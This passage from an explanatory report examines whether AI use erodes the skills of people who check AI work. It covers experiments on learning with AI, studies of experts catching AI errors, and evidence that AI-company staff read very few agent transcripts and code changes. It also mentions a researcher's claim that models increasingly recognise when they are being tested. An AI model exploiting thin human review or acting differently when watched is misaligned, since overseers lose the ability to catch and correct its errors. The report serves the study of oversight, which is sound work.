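The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the hand coders, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The lowest scores came from those who used the assistant much as a reviewer uses an automated checker. But these people may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling, and Anthropic does not claim that how people used AI caused their scores. The newsletter Engineer's Codex also points out that the best result comes from only two people.

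Engineer's Codex also objects that the quiz did not test writing code, the task AI helps with most, and that 35 minutes with a tutorial is too short to count as skill formation. The first objection matters less for overseers, whose job is to find errors in code they did not write. The second is harder to answer, because Shen and Tamkin themselves say that skills take months or years to form, and they did not retest participants later. They predict, but have not shown, that AI agents will harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less from the user.

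### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics problems and then sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, and the classes had four 90-minute sessions, according to the broadcaster KQED. One group practised with only their notes and textbook, another also had a chat tool much like ChatGPT, and the third had a guided tool that gave hints without revealing the answer.

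During practice, students with the unrestricted tool did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the guided tool did 127% better. On the exam, the unrestricted group did 17% worse than students who had never had AI, and the guided group did about the same. For example, if a class without AI solved 30 of 100 problems both in practice and on the exam, a class with the unrestricted tool would solve 44 in practice and 25 on the exam, and a class with the guided tool would solve 68 in practice and about 30 on the exam.

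A teacher who saw only the practice scores would conclude that both tools worked. Students who used AI, even the high achievers, were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. Shen and Tamkin's participants judged their learning more accurately, since those who coded by hand rated their own learning higher than the AI users did. But they gave those ratings after the quiz, which may have shown them what they had missed.

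The guided tool prevented the harm without producing a gain. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, a study by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, found something similar among adults. In an experiment with 573 people, the researchers gave consultants access to ChatGPT and training in using it for data science tasks outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT did better on all three tasks, but the study found no evidence that they could answer technical questions better without it afterwards. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that such people are "borrowing skills from the AI".

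### Learners who kept their gains

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who studied 5,172 customer-service staff at a company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that staff with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, with the largest gains among newer and less skilled workers.

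The assistant sometimes went down, so the researchers could see how people worked without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that during these outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they had it. Less experienced staff had also begun to communicate more like the strongest performers. An unplanned outage is close to the situation that worries Gan and Gan.

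But the evidence concerns one type of work at one firm, and Tsipursky calls the findings from the outages suggestive. The job also differs from overseeing AI. A worker can reuse a good reply they remember, while an overseer has to notice when a plausible suggestion is wrong. Handling chats faster does not show that workers got better at noticing such errors.

AI has also helped some students learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems in four subject areas. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. They did at least as well as those whose help was written by human tutors. The group without help was easier to outperform than the students without AI in Bastani's study, who still had their notes and textbook.

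Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues at the University of Minnesota ran a trial with about 100 law students to test whether using AI to pull together legal materials would leave them struggling to apply the rules without it. Students who used AI at first did better later, even after the researchers took it away, according to the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Part of the gain may have come from the AI explaining these particular rules more clearly, which would not make students better at reading new materials alone. The researchers warned that skills might still fade with long-term use, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) notes that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

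Chess offers evidence over a longer period. Yao describes research by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Contests ban computers, so the ratings measure unassisted skill. In medicine, the inexperienced endoscopists in the Norwegian study were about as good after AI as before it.

### Patent lawyers reviewing drafts alone

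An experiment on patent lawyers comes closest to testing what overseers do. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, randomly gave an AI drafting tool to some of 133 lawyers at 11 US firms and followed the whole group for three months. Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing which lawyers had the tool. The drafts of lawyers with AI were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90 (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*).

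At the end, everyone reviewed and marked up a patent draft without AI. The lawyers who had been using AI did 0.32 standard deviations better than the others, according to The Signal, a newsletter. Senior lawyers gained 0.45 standard deviations, but juniors (those with less than seven years' experience) gained nothing on average. Juniors had improved the most while they had the tool, so a firm that looked only at finished drafts would have thought they were learning the most.

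The juniors' scores were also more spread out than those of juniors who had not had AI, with more good results and more poor ones. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Autor told Fortune that young professionals "need to beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

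The finding about juniors comes from only 24 people who did the unassisted review, seven of whom had worked without AI, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). By a rough calculation, comparing 17 people with seven could miss a true difference of almost a full standard deviation in either direction, so juniors may have gained as much as seniors or lost a good deal. About a third of the lawyers dropped out before the end, and Google paid for the experiment, supplied the tool and employed six of the seven researchers. The juniors were also qualified lawyers who had started learning the job before the experiment. The experiment suggests that people with a foundation can learn to review better by working with AI, but it doesn't show what happens to people without that foundation.

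### Why the results differ

Learners in the more successful cases did most of the thinking themselves and usually found out whether they had got it right.

| Learners | What the AI did | What the learners did | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| School students, unrestricted tool | Gave answers on request | Often used it as a crutch | Worse than students who never had AI |
| School students, guided tool | Gave hints | Worked out the answers | About the same as students who never had AI |
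| Programmers learning Trio | Wrote code or explained it | Half handed over much of the work | Worse on average |
| Customer-service workers | Suggested replies | Handled the chat and saw the customer's reaction | Faster than before they had AI |
| Law students | Helped pull together the materials | Applied the rules themselves | Better than students who did it all alone |
| Chess players | Played against them | Chose every move | Higher ratings |

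Tsipursky suggests that feedback explains the difference between the school students and the customer-service workers. A worker who revises a suggested reply sees how the customer responds and can do better in the next chat, whereas a student who copies a solution misses the practice the exercise was meant to provide. Tsipursky acknowledges that this is a hypothesis, because the studies did not vary feedback separately from other factors. Bastani's experiment comes closest to a fair test because each class got its tool at random, but the guided tool differed from the other in more than one way.

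Seeing the answer first does not always harm learning. Two of Shen and Tamkin's highest scorers had the assistant write the code before they understood it, then asked it questions until they did. What learners do with an answer may matter more than when they get it. The design of the tool also affects how much they do with it. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners using a tool built for learning gained 0.56 standard deviations more than learners using a plain assistant. The researchers measured those gains immediately, and the comparison cannot show whether either group learned more than it would have without AI.

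Telling learners that a test without AI is coming isn't enough. Shen and Tamkin's programmers knew that a quiz would follow, and Bastani's students sat an exam after practising, yet many in both studies let the AI do the work. The stakes were low, though. The programmers received a flat fee, and the researchers asked them to work as fast as they could.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Unable to see who used AI, Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, those who showed these signs more strongly (by one standard deviation) gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT appeared, roughly 6% of the average gain. Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear disadvantage. Among recent entrants to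 one of those contests, a larger increase in these signs of AI use went with higher team scores, though that result could be due to chance.

Yao interprets this to mean that the qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI to support their practice and kept out those who used it to avoid practising. Another possible explanation is that talented programmers do well however they practise. The signs of AI use are also ambiguous, because someone who improves without AI will also solve more problems at the first attempt. Still, this is some of the only evidence covering years of learning, and the average harm it shows is small.

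### Where will future overseers train?

To learn well with AI, people need somewhere to learn, and in many professions that has been an entry-level job. Many of today's code reviewers learned by writing code. Law firms taught junior lawyers partly by having them research and write memos, which senior lawyers then used in their arguments. A partner at the US firm Quinn Emanuel told Fortune (2025) that AI has allowed lawyers there to "invert" this process, with AI drafting work that juniors once did.

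Surgical trainees faced a similar problem when hospitals adopted robots, because the expert at the console could do more of the operation alone and needed them less. Yao cites research by Beane, who found that the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working and that some trainees found unofficial ones. Some people will probably find a way to learn under AI too, but an organisation that needs a steady supply of skilled overseers can't rely on their initiative.

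In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported that when they worked with AI they less often stepped through code with a debugger, read documentation, discussed problems with colleagues or reviewed other people's proposed changes. They also more often lost track of what their code was meant to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. If these self-reports are accurate, programmers still practise the skill that overseers most need, but with less of the reading and discussion that might help them understand the bugs they find. An hour spent fixing bugs with AI's help may also teach less than an hour spent fixing them alone.

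Some occupations also have fewer entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16% relative to other jobs, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The falls were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces the work rather than helping people do it. A British study summarised by the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, likewise found that firms using AI hired fewer juniors.

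These figures cover all exposed jobs, so they are weak evidence about AI evaluators or safety researchers. They also measure employment rather than skill, and the young people who were hired may be learning as much as their predecessors did. The trend could also reverse. The think tank's summary emphasises that AI tends to improve the work of inexperienced people most, which might eventually give firms a reason to hire more of them.

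The larger claims are forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the AccComp study, told Scientific American that the next generations of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well if they lack hands-on experience. If either is right, the shortage of reviewers will appear late, because a firm that stops hiring 23-year-olds this year will still have plenty of experienced reviewers for a decade before it has nobody to replace them.

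Firms could respond by giving entry-level workers the job of checking AI's work, but novices may be the least suited to it. *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (Schwarcz, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawyers often struggle to understand AI's answers to complex or unfamiliar questions well enough to evaluate them, and that junior lawyers struggle most. A junior who checks AI drafts all day would get plenty of practice, but might not know enough to learn from it. Whether people can learn to check work they have never learned to do depends on how much the skills of checking and doing overlap.

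## Does catching errors need the same skills as doing the work?

The worry about overseers is based on the assumption that catching an AI's mistakes takes the same skills as doing the work. If checking is a separate skill, programmers who review AI's code every day might stay good at checking even if they forget how to write code. The answer seems to depend on the kind of mistake. Almost anyone can confirm some errors with a quick test, but others are hard to see without knowing how the work should have been done. In studies of people judging AI output, experience usually helped doctors resist bad advice but made no detectable difference for programmers, and even experts missed many errors.

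### Why checkers may need to be doers

Checkers notice errors partly by comparing the work with what they expected to see, and they usually form those expectations by doing the work. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, makes this argument. Students come to understand limits by computing them, and learn a method of proof by trying it, failing and trying again. A student who has never worked through a derivation has nothing to compare a faulty one with. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) recounts a similar claim from 2003 by the mathematics educators Selden and Selden, who called producing proofs "inextricably linked" to the ability to check them reliably.

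Omissions are especially hard to catch without such expectations, because nothing on the page looks wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a set distance. A language model wrote an assertion for it, a line of code that should raise an error when the function's answer is wrong. The assertion checked only "yes" answers, so it missed every wrong "no". A reviewer would have to think of the "no" case unprompted.

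Most of the evidence that catching errors takes the same skills as doing the work is indirect. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (2008) reported that first-semester programming students who were better at tracing and explaining code were also better at writing it. A 2022 replication had a mixed result, according to the entry under the same title in FORRT's catalogue of replications. The correlation also does not show that writing code teaches people to read it, because hard-working students may do well at both.

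Sport allows a direct comparison between people who do something and people who watch it for a living. *The effects of sport expertise and shot results* describes an experiment in which basketball players predicted the outcome of free throws earlier and more accurately than coaches and journalists did. But *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* reports that other studies found players better than novices only at predicting successful shots, and one study found them worse than novices at predicting their own misses. The results for misses matter for oversight because an overseer's job is to spot errors.

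### Why checking may be a separate skill

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone who can do the algebra can substitute a claimed solution into an equation and see whether it balances, and a probability of 1.3 is wrong no matter how someone calculated it. *Ascertaining Learning* calls these checks bounded because the checker doesn't have to reconstruct the answer. Programs called formal proof checkers fully automate some checks by testing every step of a proof written in a special language.

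Psychologists also distinguish recognising something from recalling it. A person may pick a name from a list without being able to remember it unprompted. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the two are thought to rely on related but partly distinct mechanisms. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar difference in the AI models it tested, which judged the steps of difficult mathematical solutions more accurately than they produced them.

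The AI safety researcher Jan Leike relies on the difference between finding errors and judging them in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are not good at finding every bug in a large program, but if another model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is real.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, measured how much such help can matter. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects, and hid claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims were false, so the specialists must have misjudged at least about a quarter of the false ones. They then reviewed the claims again over four rounds in which AI agents disputed existing verdicts and supplied evidence, and their accuracy rose to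 90.9%. The agents also became more capable from round to round, so the gain reflects better AI as well as an easier task. The result shows how well people can judge errors that a tool has pointed out, not how well they can find errors without it.

Other checks are harder than the work. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. More often, the checker has nothing to test an answer against. For example, to decide whether a population will grow exponentially or level off, a checker needs nearly all the knowledge required to build the population model.

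In legal work, some checks take more skill than others. Looking up whether a cited case exists takes little legal skill, yet Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number was growing every year. Many of these filers probably never looked. An American public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described AI research tools citing real cases for principles that the cases do not support. This error is harder to catch because a lawyer has to read and understand the case.

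People can also become better checkers without becoming better at the work. *Less is More* (2022) reports an experiment in which 150 developers reviewed code containing planted vulnerabilities. Those instructed to look for security problems found significantly more of the vulnerabilities. The instructions did not teach programming, so some reviewers must have missed flaws because they were not looking for them. The experiment does not show that instructions would help people who are not developers.

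### Sorting work into doing and checking

Some occupations consist largely of checking. To estimate how much of each occupation is checking, Li Gan's *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) used a language model to score all 19,265 task descriptions in O*NET, a US database of occupations. Execution meant producing a first version of something, such as a report or a program, and evaluation meant judging whether it was correct and fit for use. The average occupation was 68% execution, and the average white-collar occupation was 62%. Proofreaders, underwriters, accountants and sports officials leaned towards evaluation, while programmers and mathematicians leaned towards execution.

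Gan compared the scores for 200 tasks with the judgements of four people who had not seen the scores. The scores correlated closely with the people's average judgement (0.81), but any two people differed by about 24 points on a 100-point scale. In much work, doing and checking are evidently hard to separate. A radiologist reading a scan, for instance, both judges it and produces a report.

The scores describe tasks and do not measure anyone's skill. An underwriter may spend most of the day evaluating applications, but the scores cannot show whether the underwriter learned to do this by evaluating applications, by preparing them or in a classroom.

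In Gan's economic model, people become skilled at evaluating work only by doing such work themselves, not by checking it. They lose a little of that skill each year and regain some by doing the work. If AI takes over this work from junior employees, the model predicts fewer and less skilled senior evaluators once those juniors reach senior positions. Gan says this prediction is untested. If checking also builds skill, evaluators would lose skill more slowly, or not at all.

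### Experts and novices facing AI's errors

If doing the work builds the ability to check it, experienced people should catch more of AI's errors. Kaufman and colleagues tested this with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer judged whether the AI-written assertion for each of ten short functions was correct.

The programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. Someone guessing would reject both kinds equally often, so the programmers had some skill at telling them apart, but not much. For one function, 92% accepted the correct assertion and only 10% rejected the faulty one. Their confidence averaged about four out of five whether they were right or wrong.

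The researchers found no evidence that years of experience, expertise in Python or practice at writing assertions predicted how accurately participants checked assertions. The result for practice at writing assertions counts most directly against the idea that checking depends on doing, because participants were checking the same kind of work they had practised. But most had between one and ten years of experience, so the study provides little evidence about programmers with 20. The functions were also short, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Today's models are much stronger and may make different errors.

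Experience helped more in medicine. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in blood vessels on 20 brain scans, with and without AI, and the AI marked some harmless features as suspicious. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded what happened when doctors made a first diagnosis from images of the ear and an AI disagreed.

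| What the researchers measured | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated clear despite a false AI mark | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| The same brain scans rated clear without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Ear diagnoses that were right when the doctor overruled the AI | 17% | 46.7% | 42.3% |

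On the brain scans, all three groups did about equally well without AI, but only the least experienced readers changed their ratings much when the AI was wrong. The more experienced readers may have resisted the AI's errors because they were more confident in their own reading, or better able to explain why the mark was harmless. However, each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The mammogram figures include no readings without AI, so they can't be used to separate skill from resistance to advice.

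The ear study shows how hard it is to overrule a good AI correctly. When doctors accepted an AI recommendation that contradicted their first diagnosis, they were right 96% of the time. Professors overruled the AI in 34% of disagreements, senior trainees in 16% and junior trainees in 20%. When they overruled the AI, professors were right less than half the time, about as often as senior trainees and much more often than junior trainees.

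Experience also helped radiologists find errors in written reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 radiology reports, and less senior radiologists and trainees found 80.0%. Someone who could not read a scan could still spot some of these errors, such as misspellings.

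Experts in other fields missed many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of scientific papers. One scientist checked an AI's claims about a paper's code by asking another AI, and others admitted that they had not gone through all the code, so their knowledge of the subject could not help them with the parts they had not read.

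Mathematics has the longest record of studies on checking, most of it from before AI could write proofs. Weber (2008) describes an experiment in which 13 undergraduate mathematics majors assessed a flawed proof. Six rejected it, and only two of those gave a valid mathematical reason. Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked eye movements in *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs* and found that students look more at the surface of an argument and less at its logic than mathematicians do. But when Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Some may have missed a flaw, and others may have seen it and thought it acceptable.

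### Does reviewing keep the skill alive?

Someone who reviews AI output all day sees many more examples than someone who does the work by hand. Learning from those examples depends on feedback, as relearning a lapsed skill does. Suppose Dana, the imaginary code reviewer, reviews 200 changes in a month, ten of which contain a bug. She catches six of the bugs and wrongly flags five sound changes. The people who wrote the sound changes object, so she learns about all five false alarms. The four bugs she missed go into the product. She may hear about one of them months later, when she no longer remembers why she approved the change.

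Nearly all the correction Dana gets therefore teaches her to flag fewer changes. Of the 189 changes she approved, 185 were fine, so approving seems right almost every time. If she is like Kaufman's programmers, who were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, she can't rely on her confidence to spot a mistake either. They also accepted faulty assertions in 97 seconds on average, but took 123 seconds to correctly reject one.

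Reviewing may also exercise less skill than it seems to. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers overseeing coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. A developer who does this for a year gets more practice at reading test results than at finding bugs.

Better feedback might turn reviewing into useful practice. Weber describes a study by Selden and Selden in which eight undergraduates at first judged proofs no better than chance, then improved as the interviewer's questions made them think harder about checking. This happened within a single interview, and nobody showed that the improvement lasted. Two radiologists who read the same mammogram can also learn from each other when they disagree, because one may have seen something the other missed.

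Encountering an error may lead people to check AI's work more often. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across an invented citation said they checked more often. These are self-reports, and checking more often does not necessarily mean catching more errors. Feedback may also work less well once an AI has given its opinion. According to the subtitle of *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions".

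The most encouraging example is Autor's experiment, in which senior patent lawyers reviewed drafts better after three months of working with AI. But they had both drafted with the tool and judged its output, so their improvement does not show what reviewing alone would do.

### What would settle the question

Comparing experts with novices cannot show whether checking depends on doing, because people who have done more of the work have usually also checked more of it. A better test would follow the same people over several years and measure both skills without AI help. Each year, a programmer might write ten small programs by hand and review code containing 20 seeded errors. If she completed eight programs in the first year and four in the last but found 15 errors both times, her checking would not depend much on keeping up her coding. She might still have needed to learn to code in the first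 place, so the result would be weak evidence that newcomers can skip that step.

Dana could instead still write eight programs but find only eight errors, in which case regular coding would not be enough to maintain her checking. Casner's pilots showed something like this pattern, steering better than they diagnosed faults, though they had no earlier scores for comparison.

If both scores fell together, the cause would be less clear. Dana might have become a worse reviewer because she lost the ability to write code, or because she stopped practising both. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some reviewers to write code by hand for a few hours a week and others to spend the same hours reviewing code and learning which errors they missed. If the coders later caught more seeded errors, employers would have reason to keep hands-on work. If the reviewers did as well or better,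 employers could drop much of that work and maintain reviewing skill through practice with feedback.

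## What is known about the people who check AI?

No published study appears to have tested AI evaluators, auditors or safety researchers without their AI tools and then retested them later. The programmers in Kaufman's study judged AI-written code unaided, but only once. The companies that build the most capable models publish figures on how much work AI does and how often people step in. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), they publish none on how well their staff understand that work.

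The indirect evidence, from staff accounts, company reports, code review records and interviews with developers, suggests that people read a shrinking share of what AI produces. It is much weaker evidence that they have become worse at judging what they read.

People may catch fewer errors because they have too much output to read, because they care less about reading it, or because they have become less able to judge it. Only the last of these is a loss of skill. Suppose Dana, the imaginary code reviewer, reviews 60 changes a day and finds 8 of 20 seeded errors with her checker off, down from 15. If she finds 15 again when her employer cuts her load to ten changes a day, she had too much to read. If she recovers only once her manager also starts scoring her reviews, she had been putting in less effort. If she still finds 8 with both the lighter load and the scoring, she has lost skill.

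### Staff describing their own skills

The most detailed accounts of people who check AI come from Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff, which described the "paradox of supervision". One participant worried less about working independently than about being able to use AI safely on tasks that mattered. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a flaw that Anthropic thought only experienced people would recognise. A senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what a good answer looked like, and credited that knowledge to years of coding by hand.

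Others reported little harm. One had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. Another said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning in some areas.

The participants were partly self-selected. Anthropic advertised the survey on internal channels, which brought in 68 people, and messaged another 207 directly, of whom 64 replied. It then interviewed the first 53 people to respond. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. Staff who felt pressure to do so would also have been reluctant to admit that their skills were fading, so the admissions deserve some weight. But even candid engineers can only guess how many errors they would catch without AI.

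The study also covers a period when work with AI was more hands-on than it is now. In August 2025, more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude.

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam writes that people are losing both "the ability and the will" to take real responsibility for research that models drive. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Selsam admits to barely looking at raw code any more.

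Selsam's phrase combines a loss of ability with a loss of will, and readers cannot tell from the statement how much each contributes. Barely looking at code is a habit, and Selsam, an early developer of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, may still read code very well. The statement also lists designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments among the steps that still hold back AI research, so researchers probably still practise those. Its main argument is that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, not that people are losing skill. People who publish personal warnings about AI may also not be typical of their colleagues.

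Bodkin and colleagues quote two more insiders, whose remarks suggest causes other than lost skill. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that staff had no real choice but to have one AI read another's output, although people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. The problem there sounds like too much output for people to read. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That person has lost track of the situation, which can happen to someone whose skills are intact.

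Experienced programmers outside these companies have similar worries. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper about a system for supervising coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users, nearly all of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs passing review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own codebase. Someone can lose their understanding of one codebase and still be good at finding bugs in another.

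### What the companies report

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes one company's acknowledgement that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The company added that teams may rely on models for tasks that affect the integrity of evaluations, the tests that are supposed to reveal whether a model is safe. The statement gives no indication of how often either might happen. Engineers may also approve code they don't understand because they have no time to study it.

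Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and wrote their report to alert policymakers to the risks of handing AI research over to AI. Most of their figures come from what AI companies voluntarily report. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it.

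Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, that agents at OpenAI did three days of work for each day a human researcher worked. By November the figure was 5.7 days, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If both figures measure the same thing, a researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking could have spent 160 minutes on each agent workday in September and 84 minutes in November.

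These figures support the first claim in the chain, that AI reduces the practice overseers get, at least in doing research themselves. They also show that the amount of work to check is growing quickly, but they do not measure anyone's skill.

Staff who monitor AI agents for dangerous behaviour read very few transcripts, the records of what an agent did in a session. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and staff read about 50 of these after AI has filtered and summarised them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so staff read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. This count presumably excludes engineers who look over their own agents' work.

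Volume alone could explain why staff read so few transcripts, because spending ten minutes on each of the 100,000 flagged ones would take more than 400 full-time employees. The AI has already picked out the ones they read as suspicious, so staff mostly practise judging a possible problem, which the specialists in *DeepFact* did far better than finding one unaided.

*Atria Dawn* (2026) analyses how people and agents divided the work of building Atria Dawn, an AI model for research and engineering, using 769 task records that the developers collected from 56 participants. Agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. Participants rated about a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks as infeasible without AI, given the same scope and resources.

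A task might be infeasible because nobody on the team knew how to do it or because it would have taken six months. The first case matters more for oversight, because people would be deciding whether to accept work they could not have done themselves. They might lack a skill they needed, though not because they had lost it.

### Review comments in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues measured what reviewers did instead of asking them about it. They collected code changes from 2,135 public repositories (shared stores of a project's code) belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. For each change reviewed by someone other than its author, they counted the comments that human reviewers left on specific lines. About 17% of the changes submitted in the final quarter contained markers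 that some AI tools leave in code.

The table combines their monthly figures for the first and last quarters. It leaves out 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk.

| | January to March 2024 | April to June 2026, no trace of AI | April to June 2026, traces of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 78% | 79% | 70% |
| Average lines in a reviewed change | 366 | 597 | 758 |
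| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.89 | 1.55 |

Comments per thousand lines fell by about half even on changes where the researchers found no trace of AI, mostly because those changes got larger. The average reviewed change without traces of AI grew by 63% and drew 22% fewer comments. Reviewers also left about as many comments on a change with traces of AI as on one without, although the changes with traces of AI were longer. Much the same pattern would appear if reviewers had more code to read in a fixed amount of time. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter nearly tripled over the period.

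People were still reviewing each other's work, since the share of changes reviewed barely moved among those with no trace of AI. People reviewed a smaller share of changes with traces of AI, but this difference disappeared when the researchers gave less weight to the busiest repositories and more to those with many active contributors. The clearest exception is the 42 bulk accounts, each of which merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026. But the June figure was 44% in repositories that were active throughout the study, so much of the apparent fall comes from changes in which repositories were in the data.

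Reviewers may have left fewer comments because they read less carefully, because the code had fewer problems, because an AI reviewer had already raised them, or because longer changes contained more automatically generated files, which the researchers included in their line counts. The group without traces of AI certainly includes some AI-written code, because several tools leave no marker. Changes in the mix of projects explain little of the result, since the rate fell almost as far in the 332 repositories active in every quarter. But public projects may differ from the private code of the leading AI companies.

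A count of comments also does not show whether a reviewer who wrote nothing could have found the bug. Bodkin and colleagues say the fall suggests reduced attention, but that changes in such figures do not prove that understanding has declined. Reduced attention can do harm even when reviewers have lost no skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which participation in code review predicted how many defects were found after release.

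### How developers supervise coding agents

Interviews give a better idea of why people check less. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent work and did most of their checking afterwards, which they found harder than reviewing their own code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size in code an agent had written. When an agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

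They coped by taking four shortcuts. The last column of the table gives the likeliest reason for each, judging from what the developers said.

| Shortcut | Example | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the agent's plan instead of its work | One developer said that following every step was impossible at the speed required | Too much to read |
| Trusting code that passes its tests | One found test results easier to review than the code itself | Too much to read, or less wish to read it |
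| Skimming | One looked over the names of functions and the agent's summary of its changes | Too much to read, or less wish to read it |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier | Never had the skill |

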